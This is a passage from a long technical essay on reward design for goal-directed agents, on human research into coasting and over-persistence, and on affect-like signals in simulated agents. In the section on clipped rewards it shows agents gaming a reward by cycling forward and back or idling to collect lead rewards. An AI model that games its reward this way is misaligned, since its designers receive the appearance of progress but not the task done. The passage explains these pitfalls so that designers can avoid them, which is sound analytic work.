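With k = v* = 1 and 8 units left, an agent with a speed of 1.2 gains about 1.3 by continuing, even if there is no reward for completion. An agent with a speed of 0.8 needs ten steps, so it gains 8 for progress and loses 10 for time. It should quit unless the reward for completion is more than 2.

| Speed | Steps left | Schedule reward for finishing | Completion reward needed | Completion reward needed if Φ is zero at every ending |
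|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | −2 | more than 2 | more than 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | more than 0 | more than 8 |
| 1.2 | 6.7 | +1.3 | none | more than 6.7 |
| 2 | 4 | +4 | none | more than 4 |

The last column applies Grześ's remedy for potentials at the end of an episode. The agent then gives back its progress reward whether it finishes or quits, so only the time penalty is left. Even a fast agent will then quit if the completion reward is small. A designer who applies the remedy and keeps the schedule term should therefore check that R is larger than the time penalty for the slowest run still worth finishing.

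The rule does not depend on how far ahead of or behind schedule the robot is. If two robots have 8 units left and the same speed, they should make the same choice even if one is 5 units ahead of schedule and the other is 5 units behind, because each keeps the rewards it has already received whether it stops or continues.

An agent may still quit while it is ahead of schedule. Suppose the first 4 units of a task go quickly, at 2 units per step, and the last 4 go slowly, at 0.5. After two steps the agent is halfway through and 2 units ahead. The second half would add 4 for progress and subtract 8 for time, so the agent should quit unless completion gives more than 4. It quits because the second half is slow, though an observer might think the lead made it give up. If the slow half comes first, the agent reaches the halfway point 4 units behind schedule, but it should continue even if completion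 gives nothing, because the second half adds 4 − 2 = 2.

The lead changes by ΔΦ − v* on each step, so if it starts at zero, the total reward is k times the final lead. Without a completion reward, the agent does best by ending the episode when its lead is largest, which is the halfway point in the first example. The designer could therefore remove the effect by treating the lead as the potential and setting it to zero at every ending, provided that the state includes a clock. Stopping would then cancel the agent's accumulated time penalties, and its decision would again depend only on the task's own reward.

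The past lead can still matter as evidence. A robot that doesn't know how slippery the floor is can learn about it from having covered six metres in eight steps. If a large lead makes the robot expect a higher speed, it has more reason to continue. The lead affects the decision only through the estimate of v.

A stopping rule based only on past results can do badly. *Performance Dynamics and Termination Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (Kuang and Leung, 2019) analysed a learner that receives rewards in random order and gives up as soon as the negative ones equal or outnumber the positive ones. If the full run contains m times as many positive rewards as negative ones, with m above 1, the learner gives up too early with probability 2/(m + 1). That is 67% when positive rewards are twice as common and still 33% when they are five times as common.

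Most errors occur at the start, when the learner has no lead and one setback is enough to stop it. But giving it a second chance after an initial setback helps surprisingly little. In a run with 80 positive and 20 negative rewards, the error falls from 40% to about 38%. The model understates the value of such stopping rules because it fixes the totals in advance, so a bad start means that the remaining rewards are better than average. The case for stopping after early failures is stronger where they predict later ones.

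### Clipped rewards and rewards for the lead

A designer who worries that slow agents will quit might remove the negative part of the signal, so that each step gives max(0, k(ΔΦ − v*)). Agents then lose nothing by continuing or by going backward. With k = v* = 1, an agent with a top speed of 3 can move forward by 3 and receive 2, then move back by 3 and receive 0 instead of −4. It can repeat this cycle until the episode ends, collecting 100 in 100 steps, while running straight to a goal 9 units away takes three steps and gives 6.

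This is the same problem as in the bicycle example. Clipping does some harm even if the agent can't go backward, because it rewards uneven progress. If the schedule is 1 unit per step, an agent that moves 3 units and then rests for two steps earns a total reward of 2, while an agent that moves 1 unit on each of the three steps earns 0, although both finish exactly on schedule. Without clipping, both earn a total of 0.

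Rewarding the lead itself at each step can also make an agent gain by idling, for the same reason as rewarding the level of progress instead of the change. Suppose an agent is one step from its goal with a lead of 3, k = v* = 1, and the finishing step gives only the completion reward R. If the agent finishes at once, it receives R. If it idles for three steps first, its lead shrinks by 1 per step, so it collects 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 before finishing and receiving R. Idling is still better if the finishing step rewards the lead as well, because finishing at once gives 3 + R and idling for one step first gives 2 + 2 + R = 4 + R.

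Under this reward, unlike the original one, the agent's past lead affects whether it should stay or quit. Suppose an agent has 8 units left and moves exactly at the reference rate, so its lead stays constant over the seven steps before the finishing step. Over those steps it receives a total of 21 if its lead is 3 and loses 21 if its lead is −3. The remaining work is the same in both cases, but the agent that is behind should quit unless completion gives more than 21. A bad start can therefore lead an agent to abandon a goal it could easily reach, while a good start gives it a reason to stall.

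### When coasting is the best policy

None of this explains coasting. For that, effort needs to cost something, and finishing early must be worth little more than finishing on time.

Suppose six steps remain before a deadline, and the agent needs a certain number of successes to complete its goal. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent makes an effort and 0.6 if it doesn't. The table gives the chance of completing the goal in time.

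| Successes still needed | Chance without effort | Chance with effort on all six steps | Gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | over 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.82 | over 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

If the goal gives a reward of 10 and effort carries a penalty of 0.5 per step, working hard on all six steps carries a total penalty of at most 3. When the agent needs two more successes, working hard raises the expected reward from the goal by only 0.4, so the agent should coast. When it needs five more, working hard raises that expected reward by 6.5, well above the penalty.

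Effort matters most to an agent that is behind but can still catch up. With six successes to go, the gain from effort is smaller, and with seven it is zero, because the agent can no longer finish in time. A well-trained agent might therefore ease off when far ahead, work hard when somewhat behind and give up when too far behind. Psychologists report that people also ease off when ahead, though possibly for other reasons.

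The agent doesn't have to commit for all six steps. Working backward from the deadline with the same numbers shows that an agent that needs two more successes should start by coasting, then switch to full effort for the fourth step if the first three all fail. Coasting is safe here partly because the agent can still make up for bad luck. It would be much riskier if the agent couldn't observe how many successes it still needed.

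This kind of coasting can arise in an ordinary task with a deadline, even without a reward for being ahead, as long as the agent's inputs include the time and work left. Potential-based shaping would not prevent it.

A cost per step works differently from a deadline. Suppose there is no deadline, but every step costs w until the goal is complete, and effort costs an additional c. One success takes an average of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 steps without effort and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 steps with it. Effort is worthwhile if

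1.11(w + c) < 1.67w

or in other words if c is less than half of w. Neither the lead nor the number of successes still needed appears in this condition, so an agent that should work hard when it is behind should work just as hard when it is ahead. The reward k(ΔΦ − v*) contains exactly such a cost, with w = k·v*. A designer could use it to discourage coasting, but the price is a stronger incentive to quit when the remaining work is slow.

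### What time is worth elsewhere

So far the designer has chosen v*. Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976), from biology, offers a less arbitrary choice. It concerns an animal that feeds in patches, such as berry bushes, with empty ground between them. The longer the animal stays at a bush, the more slowly it finds food there. To collect food as fast as possible overall, it should leave when its rate at the current bush has dropped to its average rate across the whole habitat, including travel time.

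For example, a bush might yield 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 berries on successive steps, with the next bush two steps away. If the animal leaves each bush after three steps, it gets 6.5 berries every five steps, or 1.3 per step. A fourth step would yield only 1, which is below the average, so three is best. If the bushes are only one step apart, the best average rises to about 1.67, so the animal should be less persistent and leave each bush after two steps.

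The schedule reward reproduces this rule if each unit of progress is really worth k and k·v* equals the average reward available elsewhere. The agent then gains by continuing only while its speed is above v*.

Unlike a berry bush, most goals give no reward until they are complete. A parcel, for example, is worth nothing until the robot delivers it. Suppose the delivery is worth 10 and the robot could otherwise earn 1.3 per step. With eight steps left, the robot should do something else, because it could earn 10.4 in that time. With seven left, it could earn only 9.1, so it should carry on. Getting closer therefore makes the robot more persistent, while the animal becomes less persistent the longer it stays at a bush. If the robot applied the animal's rule to its current reward, which is zero until delivery, it would leave immediately.

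Yael Niv and colleagues made a related argument in 2007 about how fast an animal should act. *Tamping Ramping* explains that in models of this type, the agent chooses both which action to take and how long to take over it, and maximises its long-run average reward. An action that takes time τ has an opportunity cost of τ times the average reward rate, which is what the animal could have earned in that time. *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine's role in defensive behaviour, calls the average rate an "opportunity cost for sloth", which the animal has to weigh against the energy needed to act fast.

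Suppose an action done in time τ uses 4/τ in energy and the average reward rate is R̄. The energy used plus the reward forgone, 4/τ + R̄τ, is lowest at τ = √(4/R̄). The animal should take two units of time when the average rate is 1, and one unit when it is 4. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes the best time as inversely proportional to the average reward, but with this energy term it is inversely proportional to the square root of the average reward rate. In both versions, the animal should act faster when the average reward rate is higher.

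According to *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales*, people with Parkinson's disease behave as if they underestimate the opportunity cost of time, and move slowly even when moving faster would bring more reward.

Better alternatives thus give an agent with a goal a reason to work faster and also a reason to quit. For the agent with 8 units left and a speed of 1.2, continuing was worth about +1.3 at v* = 1. If v* rises to 1.5, continuing at the same speed is worth −2, so the agent should quit. If it can speed up to 2 with little extra effort, continuing is worth +2 and it should stay. Raising the reference rate can therefore make one agent work faster and another quit, depending on how much each can speed up.

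All of this assumes that the alternatives exist. If the robot has no letters to sort and quitting merely ends the episode, any positive v* can make it abandon a delivery it should complete. If v* is too low, the robot may keep working on a slow task when it has something better to do. For a frozen agent, v* may also go out of date if better alternatives appear after training.

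## Human experiments: affect as a measure of progress

Experiments on how people respond to progress have produced two results that seem to conflict. In some, people who are ahead ease off and turn to other goals. In others, people who have already made a lot of progress stay with a goal when they would do better to leave it. A theory of what feelings are for predicted the first result.

### Two feedback loops

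Charles Carver and Michael Scheier set out the theory in 1990 and developed it in their 1998 book, *On the Self-Regulation of Behavior*. They describe a person pursuing a goal as a system with two feedback loops. A feedback loop compares a measured quantity with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature.

The first loop measures the distance to the goal. A student who has to write a 20-page chapter starts with a distance of 20 pages and writes to reduce it to zero. The second loop measures how fast the distance is shrinking and compares this speed with a reference rate. If the chapter is due in ten days, the reference rate might be two pages a day.

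According to the theory, people feel the error in the second loop as affect. (Some computational accounts of emotion use the temporal-difference error instead.) Progress faster than the reference rate feels good, slower progress feels bad, and progress at the reference rate feels neutral. Being close to the goal isn't pleasant in itself. If two students both have a reference rate of two pages a day, the one writing three a day with 17 pages left should feel better than the one writing half a page a day with two pages left.

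Carver and Scheier compare the second loop to a car's cruise control, which gives the engine more fuel when the car slows down on a hill. When the car goes too fast on the way down, it cuts the fuel and the car coasts back to the set speed. Likewise, a person progressing too slowly feels bad and tries harder, while a person progressing unusually fast feels good and eases off. Just as a simple cruise control doesn't brake, the theory doesn't claim that people try to undo their progress or get rid of the good feeling.

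Fulford, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit*, point out that few psychologists dispute the claim that slow progress makes people try harder, though people give up after enough failure. The claim that fast progress makes people ease off is less intuitive, because if good feelings acted only as a reward, people should do more of whatever caused them.

In his 2003 paper *Pleasure as a sign you can attend to something else*, Carver argued that easing off helps people manage several goals at once. He built on Herbert Simon's proposal that negative feelings interrupt what a person is doing and signal that a goal needs higher priority. Carver added that positive feelings signal that a goal can have lower priority, which frees time and attention for anything that needs them more.

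For example, suppose the student has to finish the chapter and revise for an exam by Friday, and each should take ten hours. The student plans to split four hours a day equally between them for five days. After two days the chapter has gone well and needs only four more hours, but the revision has gone badly and needs eight. If the student keeps to the equal split, each will get six more hours, which is two too many for the chapter and two too few for the revision. If the student eases off on the chapter and moves the two spare hours to the revision, both will be done on time.

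The result is what Simon called satisficing, in which each goal goes well enough but none goes as well as it could. Fulford and colleagues stress that the theory includes no claim that people switch on purpose, can't resist switching, or are wise to switch. Switching is clearly not best for the goal that was going well.

### People who are ahead ease off

Evidence for coasting was scarce for a long time. Fulford and colleagues mention a 1991 study that found professional basketball teams tended to lose the playoff game after a win. But the losers may have tried harder in the next game, so the winners may not have coasted at all.

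Their own study followed 24 adults for 21 days. Twelve had bipolar disorder in remission, and twelve had no history of a mood disorder. Each person picked three goals, such as spending two hours a day on a work project. Three times a day, they rated each goal from 0 to 4 on how much effort they had made since the last report, how much closer they had come, and how much closer they expected to come by the next report.

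The researchers subtracted expected progress from reported progress and looked at how effort changed in the following period. Effort fell by 0.34 points on average for each point by which progress exceeded expectations, and rose by 0.25 points for each point by which progress fell short.

People with bipolar disorder eased off much less. Their effort fell by 0.19 points for each point of unexpected progress, compared with 0.50 in the other group, although both groups exceeded their expectations by the same amount on average. Fulford and colleagues had predicted this difference because successes can trigger mania in people with the disorder. Someone who doesn't ease off after an early success may put in more and more effort until manic symptoms appear, though the study didn't test that last step.

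A return to normal effort could explain these results without any coasting. Suppose someone usually makes an effort of 1, progresses by 1 and expects to progress by 1. One morning this person happens to make an effort of 3, progresses by 3 and then goes back to normal. The data will show two points of unexpected progress followed by a two-point fall in effort, even though the progress had no effect on what the person did next. An unusually lazy morning would produce the opposite pattern. Fulford and colleagues checked whether time of day, age, gender or the groups' different levels of effort and expectation could explain their findings, but these checks don't rule out a return to normal effort.

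Another problem is that the highest rating on the progress scale meant the person had reached the goal. Someone who finishes early has made more progress than expected and then stops because nothing is left to do.

Thürmer and colleagues avoided the first problem by assigning feedback at random. In two experiments, participants decided whether strings of letters were words. The experimenters promised them a bonus if they gave a certain number of correct answers and a certain number of fast ones. Halfway through, the experimenters told them that their progress toward one of the two goals was above or below target.

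Participants who heard that they were ahead on one goal did worse on it and better on the other. Because the feedback was random, a return to normal effort can't explain the difference. In the first experiment, positive feedback also made people feel better. Thürmer and colleagues report that affect was a cause of both the coasting and the shift to the other goal in the second experiment. Their alternative analyses agreed with the main one except in two follow-up comparisons.

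The two goals in this task aren't independent, though, because people who answer faster usually make more mistakes. A participant who hears that accuracy is ahead of target may decide to speed up, and that decision alone could improve speed and worsen accuracy without any drop in effort.

A participant could also make this decision without feeling anything, simply by working out that correct answers beyond the target didn't increase the bonus. The experiment on the causal role of affect is therefore the most important one for Carver and Scheier's theory, in which the feeling itself makes people ease off. Fulford and colleagues didn't measure affect, so their study can't test that part of the theory.

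People may not ease off after reaching a goal if further work still pays. In *Make or break*, 79 people did the Stroop task, naming the colour of a word's letters while ignoring its meaning. They earned money for every correct answer in a time interval, but only if they reached a minimum number. They became slower and less accurate as they approached the minimum. After passing it, they were faster and more accurate than before, perhaps because every further correct answer was now certain to earn money.

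### Nearness to the goal, and different kinds of good feeling

Whether good feelings reduce effort also depends on how much of the task is left. Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg tested this in *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (2007) with a diary study and two experiments. Positive feelings about a goal led people to put in less effort and shift to another goal when they were close to reaching it, but to put in more effort when they were far from it.

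Louro and colleagues attribute the difference to people's expectations of success. Early on, good progress can convince someone that a doubtful goal is achievable and worth more effort. Near the end, it can convince them that they will reach the goal. The second case resembles optimal coasting before a deadline, where extra effort hardly changes the chance of success.

Carver and Scheier's basic model doesn't predict this reversal. In the model, the same error in the rate of progress should have the same effect on effort whether 17 pages are left or two. The model needs an addition, such as a judgement of how likely the person is to reach the goal, to explain why people far from a goal sometimes work harder when progress is good.

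Seo and Patall, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), point out that positive emotions often increase motivation. Students who feel more positive about a subject are more likely to study it, but feeling good about how their studying has gone may lead them to coast and take the next day off.

The title of their paper, *Feeling proud today may lead people to coast tomorrow*, links coasting to pride in particular. This fits the control theory fairly well, since pride is usually about something a person has already achieved. Interest is about the activity itself, so it needn't mean that the goal can wait. An experimenter who only asks people how good they feel could therefore group together an emotion that reduces effort and one that increases it.

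Progress that speeds up may have a different effect from progress that is just fast. Watola (2005), in *The Differential Effects of Position, Velocity, and Acceleration Feedback on Motivation*, gave people feedback on their level of performance, its rate of change, or how that rate was changing. When performance accelerated, indicators of motivation rose over time. Positive affect, confidence and commitment to the goal were among the measures that changed differently in the accelerating condition than in the contrasting one. Commitment isn't the same as effort, but this result doesn't fit the simple claim that people lose interest in a goal as their progress toward it speeds up.

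The goal-gradient hypothesis, another long-standing idea, is that people and animals work harder the closer they get to a goal. *Forcing your luck* describes a test in which 48 people played a game of chance with ten throws while researchers measured how fast they moved when they threw. On average, they moved somewhat faster on the last throw than on the two before it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Effort can't improve the outcome of a game of chance, so this finding is weak evidence against the hypothesis for tasks in which effort helps.

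### Staying with the fullest set

The experiments above mostly measure how hard people work. Aenugu and O'Doherty instead measured which goal people choose. In their game, players collect tokens showing cats, hats or cars, and only complete sets earn points. In each round, a player picks one kind and receives a token with a fixed probability. Players lose no progress when they switch kinds.

At any time, one kind has better odds than the other two, for example 80% against 20%, or 60% against 40%. Every 30 rounds, a different kind gets the best odds, so a player who has collected six cats may suddenly find cats hard to get.

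The first two experiments had 44 and 49 participants. In a little over 60% of rounds, the kind with the best current odds was not the kind with the fullest set. In those rounds, players chose the fullest set more often than the kind with the best odds, whatever the probabilities were. The preference was strongest when the fullest set had six of its seven tokens and the kind with the best odds had none.

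Some of these choices make sense, since a nearly complete set can be the quickest to finish even at poor odds. Aenugu and O'Doherty compared the players with an agent that considers both the odds and the number of tokens still needed, and prefers earlier rewards. In about 40% of rounds, the agent preferred a set other than the fullest one. In those rounds, players still chose the fullest set more often than the one the agent preferred. They also completed fewer sets than the agent did. In the second experiment, they did not do reliably better than an agent that valued the fullest set most.

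This comparison may even be lenient. Players were paid according to the number of sets they completed over the whole game, and tokens carried over, so a token was rarely wasted. Suppose a set needs one more token and the player has a 20% chance of getting it each round. Finishing the set would take five rounds on average. Collecting the kind with 80% odds for five rounds would yield four tokens on average, and the player could collect the missing token later, when its odds improve. A player who knows which kind has the best odds should therefore collect that kind, even if another set is almost complete, except near the end of the game.

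Players had to discover which kind had the best odds, so uncertainty could explain some of their persistence. In a third experiment, Aenugu and O'Doherty told 67 people the probabilities at the start of each block, without saying which kind had the best odds. These players completed somewhat more sets and chose the fullest set less often, but still fell well short of the agent.

Players who had left the fullest set tended to come back to it, so reluctance to change doesn't fully explain their choices. Someone who simply dislikes switching would have stayed with whatever they had switched to.

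### Momentum

Aenugu and O'Doherty suggest that people value a goal by its momentum, by analogy with physics, where momentum is mass times velocity:

goal momentum = progress accrued × current rate of progress

Progress accrued is the fraction of the set that is complete. Suppose a player has five of seven cats, with a 20% chance of getting another each round, and one of seven hats, with an 80% chance. If the player knows these odds, the momentum is 5/7 × 0.2 ≈ 0.14 for cats and 1/7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.11 for hats, so the player stays with cats. But finishing the cats takes ten rounds on average, while finishing the hats takes only 7.5. Momentum increases with the number of tokens already collected, but it doesn't measure how long the rest will take.

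In the full model, the player also has to learn the rate of progress, and learns it slowly. The value of a goal is

Q = v·m + b

where m is the fraction completed, v is the learned speed and b is a general bias toward that goal. After each round the model computes a temporal-difference error, which is γ times the new value minus the old value. It then changes v by the error times m times a learning rate, and b by the error times the learning rate.

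Suppose a player has five of seven tokens, with v = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the starting values Aenugu and O'Doherty used. The goal's value is about 0.457. If the next draw fails and γ is 0.95, the error is 0.95 × 0.457 − 0.457 ≈ −0.023. With a learning rate of 0.4, v falls from 0.5 to about 0.493, and the goal's value falls by about 3%. A player who used the same learning rate to track the odds directly would lower an estimate of 50% to 30% after the same failure. In the momentum model, a player can fail several draws in a row and still value the goal almost as much as before.

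The researchers fitted the momentum model and several others to the players' choices. One alternative was the forward-looking agent with imperfect learning. Another mixed forward-looking values with a preference for the fullest set. In a third, the player looks for the kind with the best odds and then sticks with it. All the models included a penalty for switching and a tendency to repeat earlier choices, so the momentum model couldn't fit better merely because players chose out of habit. It fitted best on average in each experiment, including on rounds the researchers had left out of the fitting.

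In the first experiment, the momentum model fitted 72% of players better than the model that finds the best odds and sticks with them. In the third, where players knew the probabilities, this share fell to 58%, and the other 42% completed more sets. People can evidently use a better strategy, at least when they know the odds.

A good statistical fit doesn't prove that people compute momentum. When Aenugu and O'Doherty simulated players with the fitted models, the forward-looking and mixed models also reproduced the main patterns reasonably well. To distinguish between the models, they ran a fourth experiment with 39 people and sets of different sizes. A set of cats needed four tokens, hats needed six and cars needed eight. A player with two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more tokens to complete either set, but the cars are 75% complete and the cats 50%.

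The fitted forward-looking model showed a preference for the short set of cats in all conditions, but people and the momentum model did not. This supports the idea that people respond to the fraction completed rather than the number of tokens left. However, the momentum model did not reproduce people's tendency to avoid hats, the middle-sized set, when the differences in odds were small.

Relying on momentum can work well when the odds change gradually. In Aenugu and O'Doherty's simulations of such games, the momentum model did almost as well as the forward-looking agent with less computation. It fell behind when the odds changed suddenly, so a person who has learned from gradual changes may be badly prepared if a promising goal abruptly becomes hopeless.

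The model also predicts that if a goal consists of many small steps, its value can fall with each step near the end, because the discount outweighs the small amount of progress. With γ = 0.9, going from 90% to 95% completed changes the first part of the value from 0.9v to 0.9 × 0.95v = 0.855v, which gives a negative error. Progress could then make a goal less attractive just before completion. This effect didn't appear in the experiments, but the task couldn't test for it because most players' fitted γ was above 0.9 and each token was at least an eighth of a set.

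### Temptation and frustration

In the fishing task used by Holton and colleagues, participants lose more by leaving a goal, because switching to another kind of seafood empties the net and only a full net earns a reward. The amount of each kind on offer drifts from trial to trial, with a 10% chance on each trial of a large jump up or down.

People can have two reasons to abandon their current goal. Its offer may fall sharply, which Holton and colleagues call frustration, or another goal's offer may become much better, which they call temptation. The researchers varied the two separately to see whether progress changes how people respond to each.

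All 30 participants in the main experiment tended to stay longer than the approximately optimal model would. Each participant's bias was fairly stable between two sessions, with a correlation measure of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. The bias also grew as the net filled up. The shorter distance to the reward doesn't explain this growth, because the model already accounts for how full the net is.

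As people made progress, both temptation and frustration had less influence on whether they left, but temptation lost more influence than frustration did. The difference was 0.63 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. Someone with a nearly full net of crab would still notice if the crab ran out, but would be less likely to switch to octopus if it became plentiful.

Holton and colleagues argue that this happens because people pay more attention to the current goal. To test this, they flashed symbols for the three kinds of seafood on a screen between decisions and asked people to click where each had been. People remembered the position of the current goal's symbol more accurately, and their accuracy for that symbol increased the longer they had pursued the goal, while their accuracy for the other symbols didn't change. Their performance didn't affect the offers, so they had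 no practical reason to favour one symbol.

People whose memory favoured the current goal more also tended to over-persist more. The correlation was 0.50, but with only 30 people the true value could plausibly be between 0.17 and 0.73. The correlation also doesn't show that attention causes over-persistence. People who care more about finishing might both look at the goal more and be less willing to leave it.

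Brain scans linked both tendencies to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Between decisions, activity there followed progress toward the goal more closely than activity in any other region. People whose activity there followed progress more closely also tended to have a larger bias toward staying (correlation 0.46). In the ventral striatum, activity related to the value of alternatives faded as people progressed, while activity related to the value of the current goal continued.

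A scan can't show that the region causes people to stay, so Holton and colleagues also tested 23 people with brain damage in various places. They searched the whole brain for areas where damage was associated with less over-persistence and found only one, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Five patients had damage there, and the four with damage at the location identified by the scans over-persisted less than both the other patients and healthy people of the same age.

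The five patients also took 0.76 fewer trials on average to fill each net than the other patients, and did about as well as healthy people. Their choices were no more random than anyone else's, so they don't seem to have forgotten the goal or clicked carelessly.

Brain damage rarely goes with better decisions, and the scans had independently implicated the same brain area. But the evidence for a causal role rests on four or five patients, and the researchers compared how quickly the patients filled nets only after seeing which ones over-persisted less. Holton and colleagues also warn that the same focus on one goal may be useful outside the laboratory, where reconsidering every alternative takes time and effort.

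### How both can be true

The experiments on coasting and those on over-persistence differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What "going well" meant | What researchers measured | What switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulford and colleagues | More progress than the person expected | Self-reported effort on each goal | Not controlled |
| Thürmer and colleagues | More progress than the target required at halfway | Speed and accuracy | People pursued both goals in the same trials |
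| Aenugu and O'Doherty | A larger fraction completed, or better current odds | Which set people chose | No loss of progress |
| Holton and colleagues | A fuller net, or a better offer for the current goal | Whether people stayed or left | All progress on the current net |

Effort and choice of goal are separate measures, so an experiment could find both coasting and over-persistence in the same person on the same day. A student may work fewer hours on a chapter that is going well and still refuse to drop it for another project. Players in the token game couldn't coast in this way because every draw took the same small effort. In Thürmer and colleagues' experiments, participants who answered faster at the expense of accuracy hadn't abandoned accuracy as a goal, since they still needed it for the bonus.

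Making a lot of progress is also different from being ahead of schedule. A player with six of seven tokens has made a lot of progress, but the token game has no schedule to be ahead of. When the odds for that set drop from 80% to 20%, progress becomes slower than the player expected. Carver and Scheier's theory predicts that the player will feel bad and try harder to finish the set. The players' persistence could therefore be a response to falling behind, in which case it wouldn't contradict the theory's prediction of coasting. Aenugu and O'Doherty didn't measure how players felt, so their results don't show whether this explanation is correct.

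The two accounts still differ on the effect of the rate of progress. In the momentum model, a higher rate always makes a goal more attractive, whereas in the control theory, a rate above the reference value lets people turn to something else. Both could hold if people first decide which goal is worth pursuing and then how much effort it needs. The difference may also depend on what additional progress is worth. The token game rewards every further set, so a player can always benefit from more tokens, while a participant in Thürmer and colleagues' experiments gained nothing from exceeding the target.

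Switching costs are the remaining difference and the only one these studies have partly tested. In the fishing task, people might stay because they hate to lose what they have collected. Aenugu and O'Doherty designed their game to remove that loss, and people still over-persisted, so losing progress can't be the whole explanation. It may still worsen over-persistence, but neither study compared high and low switching costs within the same task.

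These experiments did not test the other two explanations. The fourth token experiment separated the fraction completed from the number of tokens left, but it did not separate accrued progress from a lead. None of the four studies checked whether people who ease off on a goal are also reluctant to leave it.

A token game with a deadline could test both, if working harder made each draw more likely to succeed. All participants would have five of seven tokens, but the experimenter would tell half the participants that they needed three by now to be on schedule, and the other half that they needed six. If a lead reduces effort and accrued progress keeps people from leaving, the first group should work less hard on each draw, but both groups should be equally reluctant to switch to another set.

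## Simulations: artificial agents given affect-like signals

With an artificial agent, a researcher can fix the schedule, set the penalty for effort and control what the agent knows. Simulations could therefore separate the effect of being ahead of schedule from that of accumulated progress more cleanly than experiments with people can. But a simulation needs a formula for affect, and theorists have proposed at least three, each with different criteria for when things are going well.

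### Three formulas

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, identifies joy with a positive temporal-difference error and distress with a negative one. He uses the version from SARSA, an algorithm similar to Q-learning:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the agent takes in the new state. On this account, hope and fear are the errors that arise when the agent imagines what might happen next.

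In Carver and Scheier's model, affect is the gap between the actual and the reference rate of progress, v − v*.

The third formula combines the remaining distance with the expected success of the best action. It comes from Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*. In the theory they implement, an agent first compares its situation with its goal. If there is a gap, the agent can act, reinterpret the situation, or change or devalue the goal. Both the gap and the prospects of acting contribute to affect:

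A = A_D + A_R

For a goal of importance 1, A_D is −D while a distance D remains, and +1 once the agent reaches the goal. A_R is the probability p that the best available action leads to the goal. The theory doesn't specify these exact forms, so Hilpert and colleagues chose the simplest ones.

Each formula produces a number that may or may not influence a program's behaviour, but computing it doesn't imply that the program feels anything. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, define artificial emotion as emotion states built into a system's representations and decisions, and add that this doesn't directly imply human-like feeling. Broekens defines emotions as experiences grounded in bodily sensations, so computing δ isn't enough to meet his definition.

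### One run, three signals

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel 8 metres on a schedule of 1 metre per step. Delivery gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot's predicted speed equals the scheduled speed, and its predicted probability of success is 1.

The robot actually covers 2 metres on each of the first two steps. Then it finds a fire door closed for the first time. It estimates a 50% chance that the door will open on the next step, and otherwise expects it to stay locked. The door opens, and the robot continues at 1 metre per step.

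| Step | Distance left | v − v* | δ, if the robot expects 1 m per step | δ, if it expects the fast start | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | – | – | – | −7 |
| 1: moves 2 m | 6 | +1 | +0.05 | 0 | −5 |
| 2: moves 2 m | 4 | +1 | +0.07 | 0 | −3 |
| 3: door closed | 4 | −1 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −3.5 |
| 4: door opens, moves 1 m | 3 | 0 | +0.36 | +0.36 | −2 |
| 5: moves 1 m | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
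| 6: moves 1 m | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7: delivers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

On the first step, for example, the robot's value estimate rises from 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478 to 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590, so δ = 0.9 × 0.590 − 0.478 ≈ 0.05.

After two steps the robot is 2 metres ahead of schedule. The rate gap is positive, A is still well below zero, and δ depends on what the robot was used to. When the door opens, δ is large, although the robot is moving no faster than the schedule requires. On steps 5 and 6 only A changes, because the robot is getting closer. If a positive signal made the robot coast, the robot would coast at the start under the rate gap, at the fire door under δ if it was experienced, and only at the end under A. Finding no coasting with one of these signals would be weak evidence about the other two.

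A also does not depend directly on elapsed time. A robot 3 metres from the door has the same A after four steps as after forty, unless being late lowers its chance of success.

If used as rewards, the signals would have different side effects. The rate gap would encourage the robot to quit when the remaining work is slow, while δ computed from fixed values is potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A would encourage quitting much more strongly. Without discounting, it totals −12.5 over the seven steps, so the robot would do better to quit at once if the reward for delivery were only 1. Hilpert and colleagues don't use A as a reward.

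### Dice and corridors

Hilpert and colleagues tried their formula in two small tasks. In the first, the agent's goal is to throw a six. At the start it has no useful action, so A is −5. Once it can throw the die, its one-in-six chance of success raises A to about −4.8. In one version of the task, every number except six leaves the distance at 5. In the other, a five leaves a distance of 1, so throwing a five gives −1 and throwing a one gives −5.

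In the second task, the agent walks five steps along a corridor and has a 10% chance of falling into a trap on each step. An agent that doesn't know about the trap estimates its chance of success as 1 throughout. An accurate agent's estimate starts at 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and reaches 0.9 before the last step. If the accurate agent also registers how far it has come, A rises from about −4.4 to −0.1 just before the goal, then jumps to 2 at the goal or drops to −8 in the trap. If it registers only success or failure, A rises from −4.4 only to −4.1, and drops to −5 in the trap.

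Hilpert and colleagues call these patterns an anticipatory "lift" and a "crash", and point out that neither needed a separate module. But both patterns follow directly from the formula, so the simulation could hardly have produced anything else. A stronger test, which they leave for later work, would compare the patterns with people's reports or physiological responses.

The numbers also depend on the unit of distance. Going from no hope to certainty adds 1 to A, the same as one step of progress. If the designer measured the corridor in half-steps, distance would count twice as much relative to hope.

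Neither task can show coasting, switching or abandonment, because the agent has only one action in each state and doesn't learn. In the theory, an agent can devalue its goal, which is close to abandoning it, but the simulation leaves that option out.

### Expectations that catch up

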